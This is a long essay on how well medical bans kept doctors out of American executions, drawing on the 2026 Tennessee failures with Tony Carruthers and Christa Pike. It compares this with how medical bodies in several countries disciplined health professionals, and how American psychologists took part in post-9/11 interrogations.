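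Prison officials can hardly say they didn't know this. One of the prisoners' lawyers told WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, that attorneys for the prison department were in the room during the deposition. WPLN also reported complaints from defense lawyers that the protocol is vague about how the state must check that medical staff are licensed and in good standing.

Medicine had few ways to penalize this physician other than acting against his license. He had no hospital privileges to lose, and the anesthesiology board's rule would matter only if he held its certificate. Expulsion from the AMA, if he was a member, would not have affected his work for the prison.

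On July 15 Carruthers's sister, Tonya Hervey, filed a complaint with the Tennessee Department of Health. The Memphis Flyer published the text. Hervey alleges that the physician violated medical ethics in five ways:

- He took part in the execution at all.
- He injected lidocaine, a local anesthetic, without finding out whether Carruthers was allergic to it.
- He tried to place a central line when he wasn't qualified to.
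- He began the procedure knowing that Carruthers could still feel the needle.
- He let the search for a vein continue for nearly an hour while Carruthers was visibly in agony.

She also writes that the family believes Carruthers suffered a stroke and that the right side of his body is paralyzed.

These are allegations, and an outside doctor disputed some of them. ABC News' *Complaint accuses doctor involved in failed Tennessee execution of violating ethics* (2026) quotes Ervin Yen, a retired cardiac anesthesiologist who has witnessed many executions in Oklahoma. Yen said that a doctor who hasn't placed a central line for years isn't necessarily disqualified, and that the attempts to place a line were very unlikely to have caused a stroke. The physician declined to comment on the complaint.

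Hervey's first allegation would matter most to the AMA, but it is probably the weakest in law. Tennessee's board has adopted the AMA's whole code, which forbids a doctor to start an intravenous line for an execution. But the board makes an exception where the code conflicts with state law, and the physician's obvious defense is that he was helping the prison department carry out a lawful sentence under the state's own protocol. The courts in California and North Carolina accepted much the same argument.

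The other four allegations concern how he did the work, and a board could pursue them without deciding whether doctors may take part in executions. If Yen is right, the claim about qualifications is not strong by itself. The claim that the physician went ahead after Carruthers reported feeling the needle seems more serious, because a doctor who did that to a hospital patient might well face questions from a board. The state could reply that an execution is not medical care and that ordinary standards of care don't apply. No court seems to have settled whether they do.

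If the health department finds evidence of a violation, the possible penalties range from a warning or a fine to suspension or loss of the license. No charge had become public by late November 2026. The department keeps complaints confidential until it files formal charges and will not confirm whether it is investigating, so the complaint could be under review or already closed.

The case got this far partly because the prison's warden accidentally spoke the physician's name aloud during another execution in 2025, despite Tennessee's secrecy law. Lawyers for Carruthers used the name in a federal lawsuit within hours of the failed attempt. Without the warden's mistake, Hervey might have had nobody to name in her complaint.

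Dozens of other doctors and nurses signed a letter to Governor Lee asking for a moratorium on executions and a new procedure. The letter describes health workers who agree to take part as "those willing to set aside their professional ethics", WPLN reported. According to News From The States, the signers were asking Tennessee to find a way to carry out executions without doctors and nurses, not to end the death penalty. This request is close to the AMA's position. The governor was the more practical person to ask, since he can halt executions immediately, while a licensing board can at most remove one doctor after a long procedure.

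Over the summer, Tennessee Governor Lee had refused to halt executions. On September 30 the state tried to execute Christa Pike, who survived two doses of the lethal injection drug, as Associated Press' *Tennessee governor halts executions after Christa Gail Pike survives lethal injection* (2026) reported. Lee then stopped the year's one remaining execution and ordered an investigation, according to Tri States Public Radio's *TN governor pauses executions and orders investigation after botched lethal injections* (2026).

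The same physician attended Christa Pike's execution. He told New York Magazine that his job was to pronounce her dead and that other people had placed the lines, according to LADbible's *Doctor who oversaw Christa Pike's botched execution breaks silence* (2026). When the warden told him after about 45 minutes that she was still alive, he suggested waiting a few more minutes. Around half an hour later he judged her comatose, and after the order to stop, he called for oxygen and an ambulance. He said the drug had gone into the tissue of her arms instead of her bloodstream. He acknowledged that the team should have stopped when Pike complained of severe pain in her arms, according to Fox News' *Christa Pike’s execution doctor says misplaced IV sent lethal drugs* (2026).

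The physician supports the death penalty and does not believe that helping with executions violates his oath to do no harm. He said he was neither uncaring nor incompetent. He still had his medical license when he returned to the execution chamber for Pike, eleven weeks after Hervey's complaint.

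## Did the ban keep doctors out of executions?

The ban kept some doctors away from executions, especially anesthesiologists, but it rarely left a state without someone to do the work. States have killed more than 1,400 prisoners by lethal injection since 1982, all of them after the AMA issued its rule. Secrecy laws hide how many of those executions had a doctor's help. The available evidence comes from two surveys, a few interviews and some court cases that revealed the details.

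### What doctors said they would do

In *Physicians' attitudes about involvement in lethal injection for capital punishment* (2000), Farber, Davis and colleagues asked doctors about eight acts that the AMA forbids, from choosing an injection site to giving the lethal drugs. About half replied, 482 in all. In a 2001 follow-up, *Physicians' willingness to participate in the process of lethal injection*, Farber's group asked 1,000 randomly selected practicing doctors what they would do themselves.

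| Forbidden acts | Acceptable for a doctor (2000) | Would do it themselves (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 80% | 41% |
| Five or more | 53% | 25% |

In the first survey, 43 percent of doctors thought it was acceptable for a doctor to inject the drugs, and 74 percent thought it was acceptable to determine when death occurred. A third approved of all eight acts. Doctors who favored the death penalty or accepted assisted suicide approved of more of the acts.

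Only 3 percent of the doctors in the second survey knew of any guideline on the subject. A rule can't deter people who have never heard of it, although doctors would have a reason to look it up if a prison approached them. Farber and colleagues suggested that doctors may feel free to take part because their colleagues attach no stigma to it, but they did not test this.

Saying yes on a questionnaire doesn't commit a doctor to anything, so the surveys may overstate how many would help. They are also 25 years old. Anesthesiologists have since adopted a policy that penalizes taking part, and no later national survey seems to have repeated the questions. But a prison needs only one or two doctors. The United States has about a million, so if one in a hundred were willing, prisons could choose from about 10,000.

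### How doctors came to take part

Atul Gawande's 2006 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* is the best account of the doctors who did help. He interviewed four doctors and a nurse who had assisted with at least 45 executions in total. None was enthusiastic about the death penalty, and most had taken on the role gradually.

One of them, an internist in a small town, treated the local prison warden. The warden first asked him to see prisoners at the prison clinic, and later to watch the heart monitor during executions. When the technicians couldn't get a needle into a vein, they turned to the doctor, who placed the line. Ralph Gray had faced much the same request at the first lethal injection in 1982.

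The people Gawande interviewed stayed partly out of duty and partly because they thought the prisoner would suffer more without them. Carlo Musso, a doctor in Georgia who let Gawande use his name, opposed the death penalty but thought it wrong to abandon a dying prisoner. The internist quit after his role became public and opponents challenged his license. No board had disciplined anyone for taking part in executions, so publicity and the trouble of defending himself probably mattered more to him than any penalty.

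Five volunteers can't represent everyone who has worked in an execution chamber, and people with a guilty conscience or a bad record may have been less willing to talk. Still, the internist's story shows a weakness in the ban. He agreed to a series of smaller requests without ever having to decide whether to help kill someone by injection. By the time he placed the IV line, he was already in the room with a warden he knew.

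### When refusal stopped an execution

In 2006, two anesthesiologists stopped the execution of Michael Morales in California by refusing to help. He was due to die at San Quentin just after midnight on February 21. Records of earlier executions suggested that some prisoners had kept breathing after receiving the barbiturate, so they might have been awake when given the two painful drugs that followed.

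1. A week before the execution, Judge Jeremy Fogel gave the state a choice. It could kill Morales with barbiturates alone, or use all three drugs with an expert present to make sure he was unconscious.
2. The state chose the three drugs and hired two anesthesiologists. They expected to check that the staff followed the proper procedure.
3. An appeals court interpreted the order as requiring them to intervene if Morales woke up or appeared to be in pain.
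4. Hours before the execution, both withdrew. They called what the court expected of them "ethically unacceptable", according to Relias Media's *Group wants ban on role of physician in executions*.
5. Officials then planned to use the barbiturate alone that evening. Fogel required someone licensed to give intravenous medication to inject it, and the officials let the execution order expire instead.

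The refusal worked because a court had required a scarce kind of specialist, with a deadline only hours away. States usually have more freedom to proceed without a doctor. Relias Media cites a 2002 study that found only seven states required doctors to take an active part in executions, and four more required them just to be present.

It is unclear how much the ban influenced the two anesthesiologists' decision to withdraw. Both had agreed to attend, which the AMA already forbade, and they withdrew only when the job came to include keeping a man unconscious while he died. After Fogel's ruling, the AMA's ethics council complained publicly that he had "disregarded physicians' ethical obligations". This may have influenced the anesthesiologists, but it is hard to know because they remained anonymous.

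California has not executed anyone since, but the anesthesiologists caused only the first postponement. In December 2006 Fogel found that California's way of carrying out lethal injections was unconstitutional, partly because the state screened and trained its staff badly. Years of litigation over new procedures followed, and Governor Gavin Newsom halted all executions in 2019.

North Carolina's pause also had several causes. The state last executed a prisoner in August 2006, and its medical board threatened doctors with discipline the following January. The threat made executions very difficult to arrange, but a judge had separately blocked several executions that month because of how officials had approved the procedure. Executions still did not resume after the state supreme court removed the threat in 2009. Prisoners were challenging the procedure in court, and a new law, the Racial Justice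 Act, let them contest their sentences on grounds of racial bias. The board's threat can explain at most the first two years of the pause.

### Who takes the job when skilled doctors refuse?

If most good doctors obey a ban, prisons could be left with bad ones. Missouri in the 2000s is the best-documented example. For about a decade, the state relied on a surgeon to oversee its lethal injections. In 2006, testifying anonymously in a lawsuit brought by a condemned prisoner, Michael Taylor, he said he was dyslexic and sometimes mixed up numbers. It also emerged that he had given some prisoners half the intended dose of anesthetic. The *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* then identified him and reported that patients had sued him for malpractice more than 20 times and that two hospitals had revoked his privileges.

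Judge Fernando Gaitan ordered Missouri to put a board-certified anesthesiologist in charge of the drugs. Missouri wrote to 298 anesthesiologists living near the prison, and none agreed to help. This suggests that far fewer doctors would actually take part than the 41 percent in the 2001 survey, although a letter from a prison is easy to ignore and some of the 298 may simply have feared publicity.

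It is less certain that Missouri hired the surgeon because other doctors had refused. He had worked there for years before the state wrote its letters, and it is unclear whether officials had ever looked for anyone better. Arizona and the federal government also used him after his record became public, which suggests that they either had few other candidates or didn't much care about his record.

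The refusals didn't last either. An appeals court overturned Gaitan's order in 2007, and the legislature protected members of the execution team from professional discipline and from having their names published. By the time of the Bucklew case, Missouri had apparently found an anesthesiologist willing to take part.

The evidence from Tennessee is similar but weaker. The physician in the failed execution of Tony Carruthers was out of practice. Amy Harwell, a federal public defender representing Carruthers, told the Nashville Banner that states have to "scrape the bottom of the barrel" because most medical professionals won't take part. Harwell was trying to stop a second attempt to execute him, so she had a strong reason to describe the staff as incompetent. The state has not disclosed how many doctors it approached or how many turned it down.

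Secrecy is another possible explanation. Before Tennessee's next execution, in August, lawyers for the prisoner, Anthony Hines, asked whether the same physician would take part. The Death Penalty Information Center reported that the prison department refused to tell them, citing the state's secrecy law. Nine Republican state senators who support the death penalty had already asked the governor to publish information about the execution team so that outsiders could check whether it was ready.

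A corrections department that never has to defend its choice of doctor has little reason to choose carefully. The ban may have contributed to this problem, because states such as Illinois kept doctors' identities secret partly to protect them from discipline by their profession.

### The letters from Tennessee's doctors

Some doctors who refuse to take part in executions acknowledge that less skilled people will do the work instead. In early December 2025, a week before Tennessee was due to execute Harold Nichols, a group of doctors and other medical professionals wrote to Governor Bill Lee. According to the Memphis Flyer, they said their oath barred them from taking part in executions, so correctional staff had to act as medical professionals without the necessary training. They took no position on the death penalty.

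Most of their letter was about pentobarbital, a barbiturate. Tennessee had recently switched to executing people with a single large dose of it. The signers wrote that, in their clinical experience, the drug is unpredictable when used alone and can cause a slow and painful death. They pointed to the execution of Byron Black that August, when witnesses saw him gasp and lift his head and heard him say it hurt. They asked Lee to pause executions until a court could review the procedure in 2026, but Tennessee went ahead and executed Nichols.

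In a letter of July 2026, a group of about 40 Tennessee medical professionals asked for a pause in executions and for executions to be carried out without doctors or nurses. John Greer, a retired doctor in the group, complained about poor training and too much secrecy. Friedman (2026), in *Tennessee Medical professionals call for pause on executions*, quotes him calling the situation "a paradox". If the state has to use a medical procedure, the people best able to perform it are the ones whose ethics forbid it.

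Lee had said earlier that month that the procedure would not change. He said that the team had followed it correctly with Carruthers and that the only problem had been finding a vein. Tennessee executed Hines in August (Morgan-Rumsey, Brown and Sedovic, 2026, *Doctor in Christa Pike execution tied to earlier botched lethal injection*). The doctors' letters did not stop the next execution in either case.

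### The failed execution of Christa Pike

Christa Pike, the only woman on Tennessee's death row, was sentenced for a murder she committed in 1995, when she was 18. She has thrombocytosis, which means her blood contains too many platelets. At a three-day hearing in August 2026, her lawyers argued that the condition could cause problems with the intravenous lines. *Witnessing the Failed Execution of Christa Pike* (Sweeney, 2026) reports that they asked the state to hang her instead.

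Last-minute legal challenges delayed the September 30 execution by more than nine hours. Blakinger (2026), in *Why Tennessee’s Botched Death Row Execution Could Happen Anywhere*, reports that witnesses heard Pike cry, whimper and snore over about two hours, while the team gave her two doses of the drug. Her lawyers said her arms were swollen and blistered. WPLN reported that after the second dose failed, she lay on the gurney for another hour and a half before an ambulance took her to a hospital.

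Austin Sarat, a scholar who studies botched executions, had counted eight prisoners, including Carruthers, who survived failed lethal injections before Pike, according to the Memphis news site MLK50. But legal experts told Blakinger that Pike was the first in the United States to survive even one dose of the drugs.

Pike's case is poor evidence that a more skilled doctor would have changed the outcome. The same physician attended, but he says he didn't place the lines. Under Tennessee's procedure, a separate team does that, and the physician steps in only if the prisoner needs a central line. Pike's blood disorder may also have contributed. But if the drug missed her bloodstream, as the physician believes, an experienced anesthesiologist might well have noticed before the second dose. The medical profession's refusal to take part makes it less likely that an experienced anesthesiologist will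 be present.

After the failure:

- **Pike's recovery:** she spent several days on a ventilator and regained consciousness by October 6. Doctors discharged her a few days later, and she returned to prison. In her first public statement, at the end of October, she said that she was in constant pain and blamed the state's incompetence.
- **The investigation:** the state attorney general's office hired Ed Stanton, a former federal prosecutor, to conduct it, according to EconoTimes' *Tennessee Reviews Christa Pike Execution Attempt After IV Difficulties* (2026). Stanton had already reviewed Tennessee's lethal injections once, in 2022.
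- **The courts:** on October 7 a judge ordered the state to preserve all the evidence, as Death Penalty Information Center's *Christa Pike* (2026) recounts. Another ruling let prisoners who were already suing over the procedure add the recent failures to their case.
- **The physician:** a state legislator called on Lee to remove him, WIVK's *Tennessee Lawmaker Calls for Firing Doctor After Christa Pike Execution Failure* (2026) reported.

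Lee's halt to executions for the rest of the year gave the doctors part of what they had asked for in July, but it came only because a prisoner had survived two lethal doses.

### What states use instead of doctors

The easiest replacements for doctors are other people who can place an intravenous line, such as the emergency medical technicians Colorado used. *The absence of cruelty is not the presence of humanness*, an essay opposing doctors' involvement, points out that people who aren't doctors can place lines and inject drugs. Nurses do both every day in hospitals. Replacing doctors is harder when a prisoner has bad veins, as many older or ill prisoners do, because the team then needs someone who can place a central line.

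Other methods don't require a vein. Alabama called off Kenneth Smith's lethal injection in 2022 after failing to place the intravenous lines, and in January 2024 it killed him with nitrogen gas, the first execution by that method. Louisiana used nitrogen in March 2025, and South Carolina shot three prisoners that year. Idaho failed to find a usable vein in Thomas Creech in 2024 and has since made the firing squad its main method, starting in July 2026.

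These methods don't necessarily keep doctors out of executions. In South Carolina, a doctor examined the prisoners after they were shot and declared them dead, which the AMA counts as participation.

Tennessee could already use the electric chair instead of lethal injection. Between 2017 and early 2025 it electrocuted five prisoners and gave lethal injections to only two, according to Death Penalty News' *Records Show Tennessee Officials Have Spent Nearly $600,000 of Taxpayer Funds* (2025). The five had chosen the chair, which state law allows for older crimes. The state used it more because prisoners feared the drugs than because doctors refused to give them.

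### Was it the doctors, the drugs or the courts?

There is little sign that the ban reduced the number of executions. Executions rose to 98 in 1999, almost two decades after the AMA's rule, then fell to 11 in 2021. They have since risen again, from 25 in 2024 to 47 in 2025, according to Death Penalty News (2026), which reprinted a news report. Florida accounted for most of that increase, going from one execution to 19. In 2026, the country had carried out 13 executions by May 21, with 11 more scheduled. Any trouble Florida had finding medical staff didn't prevent it from carrying out 19 executions in a year.

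Drug shortages have probably obstructed lethal injection more than doctors have. The only American maker of sodium thiopental, the anesthetic in the original three-drug method, stopped producing it in 2011, and the European Union restricted exports of execution drugs later that year. States had to find other drugs and suppliers, often at high prices. Arizona tried to import thiopental from India, but customs officers seized it. In 2020, the state paid $1.5 million for 1,000 vials of pentobarbital, the Death Penalty Information Center reported.

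Alabama legalized execution by nitrogen in 2018 and South Carolina added the firing squad in 2021, largely because both states were struggling to obtain drugs for lethal injection. It is unclear how much doctors' refusal to take part contributed to either decision, since legislators had several reasons to want a method that required neither drugs nor access to a vein.

Tennessee has had trouble with execution drugs and with medical staff at different times. In 2022 Governor Lee called off the execution of Oscar Smith because officials hadn't tested the drugs for endotoxins (toxins from bacteria). He then paused all executions, and *Gov. Lee Calls for Independent Review Following Smith Reprieve*, from the Tennessee Governor's Office, gave the missing test as the reason. The doctors' ban played no part. The failure with Carruthers in 2026 began when staff had trouble with a vein.

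In November 2026 Tennessee asked a court to stop Pike's lawyers from taking samples of the pentobarbital, because testing them might reveal the supplier. The state warned that it could lose its supplier and would be unlikely to find another, WPLN reported. The state had made no such claim about its physician, whose name had been public for months and who had come back to work after the first failure. Drug companies are better placed than doctors to stop executions by refusing to take part, because a state has so few companies to turn to.

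## What happened to health professionals who helped with torture?

Most health professionals who help with torture keep their licenses, but medical bodies and courts have punished some of them. No American licensing board is known to have punished a health professional for helping with an execution. Miles (2015), in *Medical Associations and Accountability for Physician Participation in Torture*, counted 85 doctors who had been punished since 1975 for abetting torture or war crimes. They came from 16 countries, not including the United States.

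Steven Miles, a medical ethicist at the University of Minnesota, keeps the list and campaigns for more doctors to be punished. The list can include only cases that become public. He counted 36 doctors punished in the previous thirteen years (Miles, 2014). A year later he counted 51 since 2000, so newly discovered older cases probably explain part of the rise. Licensing boards had held about two-thirds of the hearings and criminal courts the rest. He also listed 89 countries where doctors had collaborated with torture and nobody had punished them.

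### What the rules forbid

American judges, rather than a medical body, held the first trial of doctors for such crimes, at Nuremberg in 1946 and 1947. They tried 23 people, 20 of them doctors, mainly for deadly experiments on concentration camp prisoners and for the killing of disabled patients. They convicted 16 and sentenced seven of them to death. Their judgment included ten principles, now called the Nuremberg Code, which forbid experiments on people who haven't freely consented. The code is about research, so it doesn't cover a doctor who checks whether a prisoner can survive another beating.

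The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, formed a month after the Nuremberg verdicts. It called on the German medical associations to expel doctors who had taken part in torture, who would then have lost their licenses. According to Miles, only a few of these several hundred doctors faced any punishment, and none of their Japanese counterparts did. The next doctor he lists is Dimitrios Kofas, whom a Greek court martial jailed in 1975 for his work for the country's military junta. Miles thinks Nuremberg had little influence on later cases because foreign powers ran the trial and left no institution to carry on its work.

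The main professional rule against torture is the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Tokyo* (1975). It applies in war as well as peace, whatever the prisoner has done, and forbids a doctor to:

- countenance, condone or take part in torture or other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment
- supply premises, instruments, substances or knowledge for it, or to weaken a victim's resistance
- be present while anyone uses or threatens it

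The declaration also forbids doctors to force-feed a prisoner who refuses food and understands the consequences. Its ban on supplying knowledge resembles the AMA's later ban on giving technical advice about executions.

The UN General Assembly's *Principles of Medical Ethics relevant to the Role of Health Personnel* (1982) apply to other health workers as well as physicians. They condemn both active and passive involvement in torture. Health workers may have a professional relationship with a prisoner only to evaluate, protect or improve the prisoner's health. They may not use their skills to assist an interrogation in a way that could harm the prisoner, or certify anyone as fit for a harmful punishment. The principles allow no exception for public emergencies.

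Neither text sets a penalty. The World Medical Association's members are mostly national associations, and its General Assembly resolutions don't bind licensing boards, so enforcement depends on someone in the doctor's own country. India's medical council, for example, added a ban on abetting torture to its code. About two months later, doctors gave a person under interrogation sodium pentothal, a sedative reputed to be a truth serum. Defenders said this wasn't torture because it caused no pain. The council didn't even ask the doctors for an explanation, according to *Of ethically compromising positions and blatant lies about ‘truth serum’*.

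### Six doctors who were punished

| Doctor | Conduct | Penalty | Delay | Who forced the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Shibata, Brazil | Left signs of torture out of a medical report | License revoked in 1980, restored in 1981 | 5 years | Opposition doctors who had won a council election |
| Ricardo Fayad, Brazil | Helped with torture at an army center | License revoked in 1994 | Over 20 years | Former prisoners, a human rights group and a former classmate |
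| Carlos Pérez, Chile | Examined a prisoner at a secret police site | One-year suspension from the medical association | 2½ years | The association's newly elected leaders, after a magazine article |
| Guido Díaz, Chile | Examined a prisoner who died, then tried to hide the cause | Expulsion from the association | About 2 years | The same leaders |
| Benjamin Tucker, South Africa | Neglected the injured Steve Biko | Struck off in 1985, later reinstated | 8 years | Six doctors who sued the medical council |
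| Derek Keilloh, Britain | Lied about Baha Mousa's injuries and failed to protect other prisoners | Struck off in 2012 | 9 years | A public inquiry and the medical regulator |

In Chile, doctors investigated their colleagues while the dictatorship was still in power. After Augusto Pinochet's coup in 1973, the military chose the leaders of the national medical association, the Colegio Médico. Rivas Larrain (1988), in *Action Against Doctors Involved in Torture*, recalls that these leaders heard reports of doctors helping with torture and did nothing. In the early 1980s the government let members elect their leaders again but ended the association's ethical authority over the whole profession. Opponents of the regime won the election, and Rivas became an officer of the association.

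The Chilean medical association's first case began with an August 1983 *Newsweek* article about doctors who examined prisoners at a secret police site to make sure they could endure more torture. Secret police had kidnapped María de los Ángeles Sanhueza and tortured her there in March 1982. The association took statements from her, an eyewitness and the doctor, Carlos Pérez, who confirmed that her medical records were genuine. It suspended him for a year in November 1984. The association relied on the Hippocratic Oath and its older code because it wrote its explicit rule against torture only after the events, according to Colegio Médico de Chile's *Informe Comisión Verdad y Memoria* (2023).

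Guido Díaz's conduct was worse. Secret police arrested Mario Fernández in October 1984, and he died of torture the next day. Díaz, who had worked with the secret police for years, had examined him in a secret building without asking whether he had been tortured. He then misled the doctors at the hospital where Fernández died and asked them to falsify the cause of death. The association expelled Díaz and suspended a second doctor for six months.

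It is unclear how many others the association punished. Its 2023 history describes three inquiries into six doctors. But Juan Luis González, its president in the 1980s, claimed in *The Work of the Medical Association of Chile* (1988) that it had investigated 15 and expelled almost all of them. *Doctors Expose Medical Role in Torture* (Gonzalez and Rivas, 1986), a newspaper article, mentioned only two expulsions and five open cases. The 2023 history cites minutes and judgments, so its figure of six is probably closer to the truth.

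Expulsion didn't stop anyone from practicing, and Rivas complained that the armed forces promoted doctors who tortured. The leaders faced threats over the inquiries. The government jailed González and Rivas in 1986, although this was for helping to organize protests against the regime.

In 1978, while Brazil was still under military rule, a reform movement won about 70 percent of the vote for São Paulo's medical council. The new members investigated Harry Shibata, the head of the city's morgue, who had examined a former congressman after his torture in 1975 and reported no signs of it. They revoked Shibata's license in October 1980. A week later, the government passed a law that gave professional bodies only five years to punish misconduct. The federal medical council, which conservatives still controlled, restored his license at the end of 1981 (Weinberg 2019, *With colleagues like that,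 who needs enemies?*).

Ricardo Fayad, an army doctor in Rio de Janeiro, kept his license until after democracy had returned. Luiz Roberto Tenório, a medical school classmate who had secretly treated members of the armed opposition, testified against him. Rio's medical council opened the case in 1988 but suspended the investigation for long periods. It revoked Fayad's license in May 1994, two months after Brazil's president had approved his promotion in the army. The federal council upheld the decision, but a judge ruled in 1996 that medical councils couldn't discipline military officers. A higher court restored their authority in 2001. Fayad won another appeal in 2004, after he had retired.

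Health professionals who helped with torture were rarely punished. Brazil's truth commission, which reported in 2014, named 51 doctors among 377 people responsible for serious abuses under the dictatorship. Medical councils revoked the licenses of only a few of these doctors.

South Africa's medical council resisted taking any action against the doctors responsible for the care of Steve Biko, an anti-apartheid leader who died in September 1977 of head injuries suffered during a police interrogation. Evidence at the inquest indicated that the doctors had failed to ask about the injuries and had issued incorrect medical reports. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *S. Africa doctors absolved of role in Biko death* that the council decided in June 1980 not to discipline them. The country's medical association supported the council and implied that critics had political motives, according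 to truth commission material published by SABC, the national broadcaster.

Six doctors took the council to court. In January 1985 the Pretoria Supreme Court ordered it to hold a disciplinary hearing and pay the costs of the case, allAfrica reported. Benjamin Tucker and Ivor Lang were found guilty at the hearing. Tucker was first given a three-month suspension that would take effect only if he reoffended within two years, according to South African History Online's *The Pretoria Supreme Court orders for an inquiry into the doctors' treatment* (2012). The full council then removed him from the register instead, but reinstated him some years later. Lang was cautioned and practiced for five more years before retiring.

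*Biko to Guantanamo* (Nicholl, Jenkins and colleagues, 2007) credits the penalties to grassroots efforts by doctors after the regulators failed to act firmly. Trefor Jenkins was not a neutral observer, since he was one of the six who sued, but the council's 1980 decision supports his account.

The British case took even longer, although Britain was a democracy with an independent regulator. Baha Mousa, an Iraqi hotel worker, died in British army custody in Basra in September 2003 after soldiers beat him and other prisoners. His body had 93 injuries. Derek Keilloh, the army doctor who tried to revive him, said he had seen only dried blood around Mousa's nose.

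A public inquiry reported on the death in 2011. In December 2012 a medical tribunal found that Keilloh had been dishonest about the injuries and had failed to protect the other prisoners, and struck him off the medical register. The tribunal didn't have to show that he had taken part in any beating. Many doctors who helped torturers did so by signing false records, which a regulator can punish as dishonesty. Bioethics Today's *Military Doctors and Deaths by Torture* used the case to criticize medical communities that quietly tolerate doctors who help with torture.

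### How American psychologists kept a role in interrogations

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US military and the CIA used doctors and psychologists at prisons where interrogators abused detainees. In *Neglect of Medical Evidence of Torture in Guantánamo Bay*, Iacopino and Xenakis (2011) reviewed the records of nine men at the US military prison in Cuba and concluded that medical staff had failed to document, or had concealed, evidence of deliberate harm. According to *Medical Complicity in Torture at Guantánamo Bay* (2011), an editorial in the same journal, the detainees' lawyers had recruited both researchers. The nine cases therefore can't show how common such neglect was.

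In 2006 the AMA forbade doctors to conduct or directly take part in interrogations, or to monitor them with the intention of intervening, but it let them help develop humane interrogation strategies for general training. The American Psychiatric Association, whose members are medical doctors, issued a similar statement that year. Psychiatrists could train military staff to recognize mental illness, but they were not to sit in on an interrogation or suggest techniques for a particular prisoner.

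The Pentagon responded in June 2006 by announcing that it would try to use psychologists instead of psychiatrists to advise interrogators. Psychologists aren't medical doctors, and the American Psychological Association had already approved the work. Colorado had similarly turned to emergency technicians for executions.

The psychologists' association set up a task force in 2005, after press reports that psychologists were advising interrogators at Guantánamo. Six of the nine voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies. The group met for one weekend in June and concluded that psychologists could ethically advise on interrogations as long as they did not take part in torture. The association's board adopted the report within days instead of waiting for the larger council that normally sets policy.

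The report condemned torture but left psychologists to rely largely on the government's view of what counted as torture, at a time when Justice Department lawyers had secretly approved waterboarding. Since 2002, the association's ethics code had also allowed psychologists to follow the law if they couldn't resolve a conflict between ethics and the law.

Critics within the association tried to change the policy through its council, with little success, and then petitioned for a vote of the whole membership. In September 2008 members voted 8,792 to 6,157 to bar psychologists from working at sites that violated international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked for the detainees or for an independent human rights group. But the leadership did not treat the result as an enforceable part of the ethics code. In 2010 the association closed the gap in the code by adding that the code could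 never be used to justify violating human rights.

A book by the journalist James Risen renewed the controversy in 2014, and the association hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. His July 2015 report was more than 500 pages long and relied heavily on internal emails. Hoffman concluded that association officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the ethics guidelines loose enough to restrict military psychologists no more than the department's own rules did.

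According to Hoffman, Stephen Behnke, the association's ethics director, worked out the task force's position with Morgan Banks, an Army psychologist on the task force. They chose general wording over a list of forbidden techniques. Behnke also consulted military psychologists on how to defeat stricter proposals from members, and without the board's knowledge he received Pentagon money for training interrogators. Hoffman also found that the ethics office had handled complaints in ways that protected psychologists who worked for the government.

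Hoffman thought the main motive was to please the Defense Department, which employed many psychologists and had helped the profession grow. He found no evidence that the officials knew of a program of abuse, but he thought they had good reason to suspect one and had avoided finding out. Behnke, Banks and others disputed his account and sued for defamation in 2017. They argued that military rules had already forbidden abusive techniques by 2005, so guidelines that matched those rules were not a cover for torture.

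Even if they are right about the military's rules, an association that lets an employer help write its ethics policy can't be much of an independent check on that employer. An association of AI researchers would face a similar danger if many of its members worked for frontier labs.

In August 2015 the American Psychological Association's council voted, with only one member opposed, to ban psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. The ban covers advice on conditions of confinement that might help an interrogation. It also bars psychologists from treating detainees at sites that violate international law, unless they work for the detainee or an independent group. It doesn't apply to ordinary police work in the United States.

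By the end of 2015, the general responsible for Guantánamo had responded to the ban by withdrawing psychologists from work with detainees, including mental health care. In January 2016 a senior defense official asked the association to reconsider, arguing that nobody could predict what future conflicts would require. The association kept the ban, and in 2018 its council rejected a proposal to let military psychologists treat detainees at Guantánamo again.

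The association couldn't revoke licenses, but its rule changed what the Pentagon did. The Pentagon gave up fairly little, however, because President Barack Obama had ended the CIA's program in 2009 and limited interrogators to the methods in the Army's manual. By 2015, the practices that had caused the scandal were long over. The association had given its approval in 2005, when a ban might have mattered most.

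### Complaints against the interrogation psychologists

While the dispute continued, psychologists and human rights lawyers asked state licensing boards to act against individuals.

| Psychologist | Role | State | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Leso | Advised interrogators at Guantánamo in 2002 | New York | In 2010 officials refused to investigate |
| Larry James | Senior Army psychologist at Guantánamo | Louisiana and Ohio | Both boards dismissed the complaints |
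| James Mitchell | Helped design the CIA's interrogation program | Texas | In 2011 the board dismissed the complaint for lack of evidence |

New York's officials decided that Leso's work at Guantánamo wasn't the practice of psychology, because he had no patients there. Several states use the same argument to protect execution doctors. The argument is even less convincing in Leso's case, since the military had put him on the interrogation team because he was a psychologist. Steven Reisner, the psychologist who had filed the complaint, went to court, but a judge ruled in 2011 that he had no right to sue. Georgia's courts had similarly turned away the doctors who wanted an investigation of executions.

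The psychologists' association also received a complaint about Leso and closed it at the end of 2013, after almost seven years, without charging him.

The only significant legal setback for any of these psychologists came in a civil court. Two former CIA prisoners and the family of a third, who had died in custody, sued Mitchell and his partner, Bruce Jessen. The case ended in 2017, shortly before trial, with a confidential settlement, which doesn't affect a psychologist's license.

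### Why some boards punished torture

Unlike American executions, torture is illegal, so a council that punishes a doctor for helping with it doesn't have to defy a law that authorizes the work, as North Carolina's medical board would have had to do. But that can't be the whole explanation, because American boards didn't punish anyone for torture either. The psychologists could say that government lawyers had approved the techniques, and the boards dismissed the complaints without deciding whether that approval was a defense.

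A change of government helped in some countries but wasn't always necessary. Fayad would probably have kept his license if the Brazilian military had stayed in power. But São Paulo's council punished Shibata under military rule, Chile's association acted under Pinochet, and South Africa's council struck off Tucker nine years before apartheid ended. In the United States, Obama rejected the old methods after taking office in 2009, but his administration prosecuted none of the officials who had approved them.

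Control of the professional body seems to have mattered more. In São Paulo and Chile, doctors elected new leaders who wanted to investigate. The South African doctors couldn't replace their council, but they got a court to order it to act. American psychologists eventually changed their association's policy by voting and organizing, but they had no such power over the licensing boards, whose members governors usually choose, and the courts wouldn't help them.

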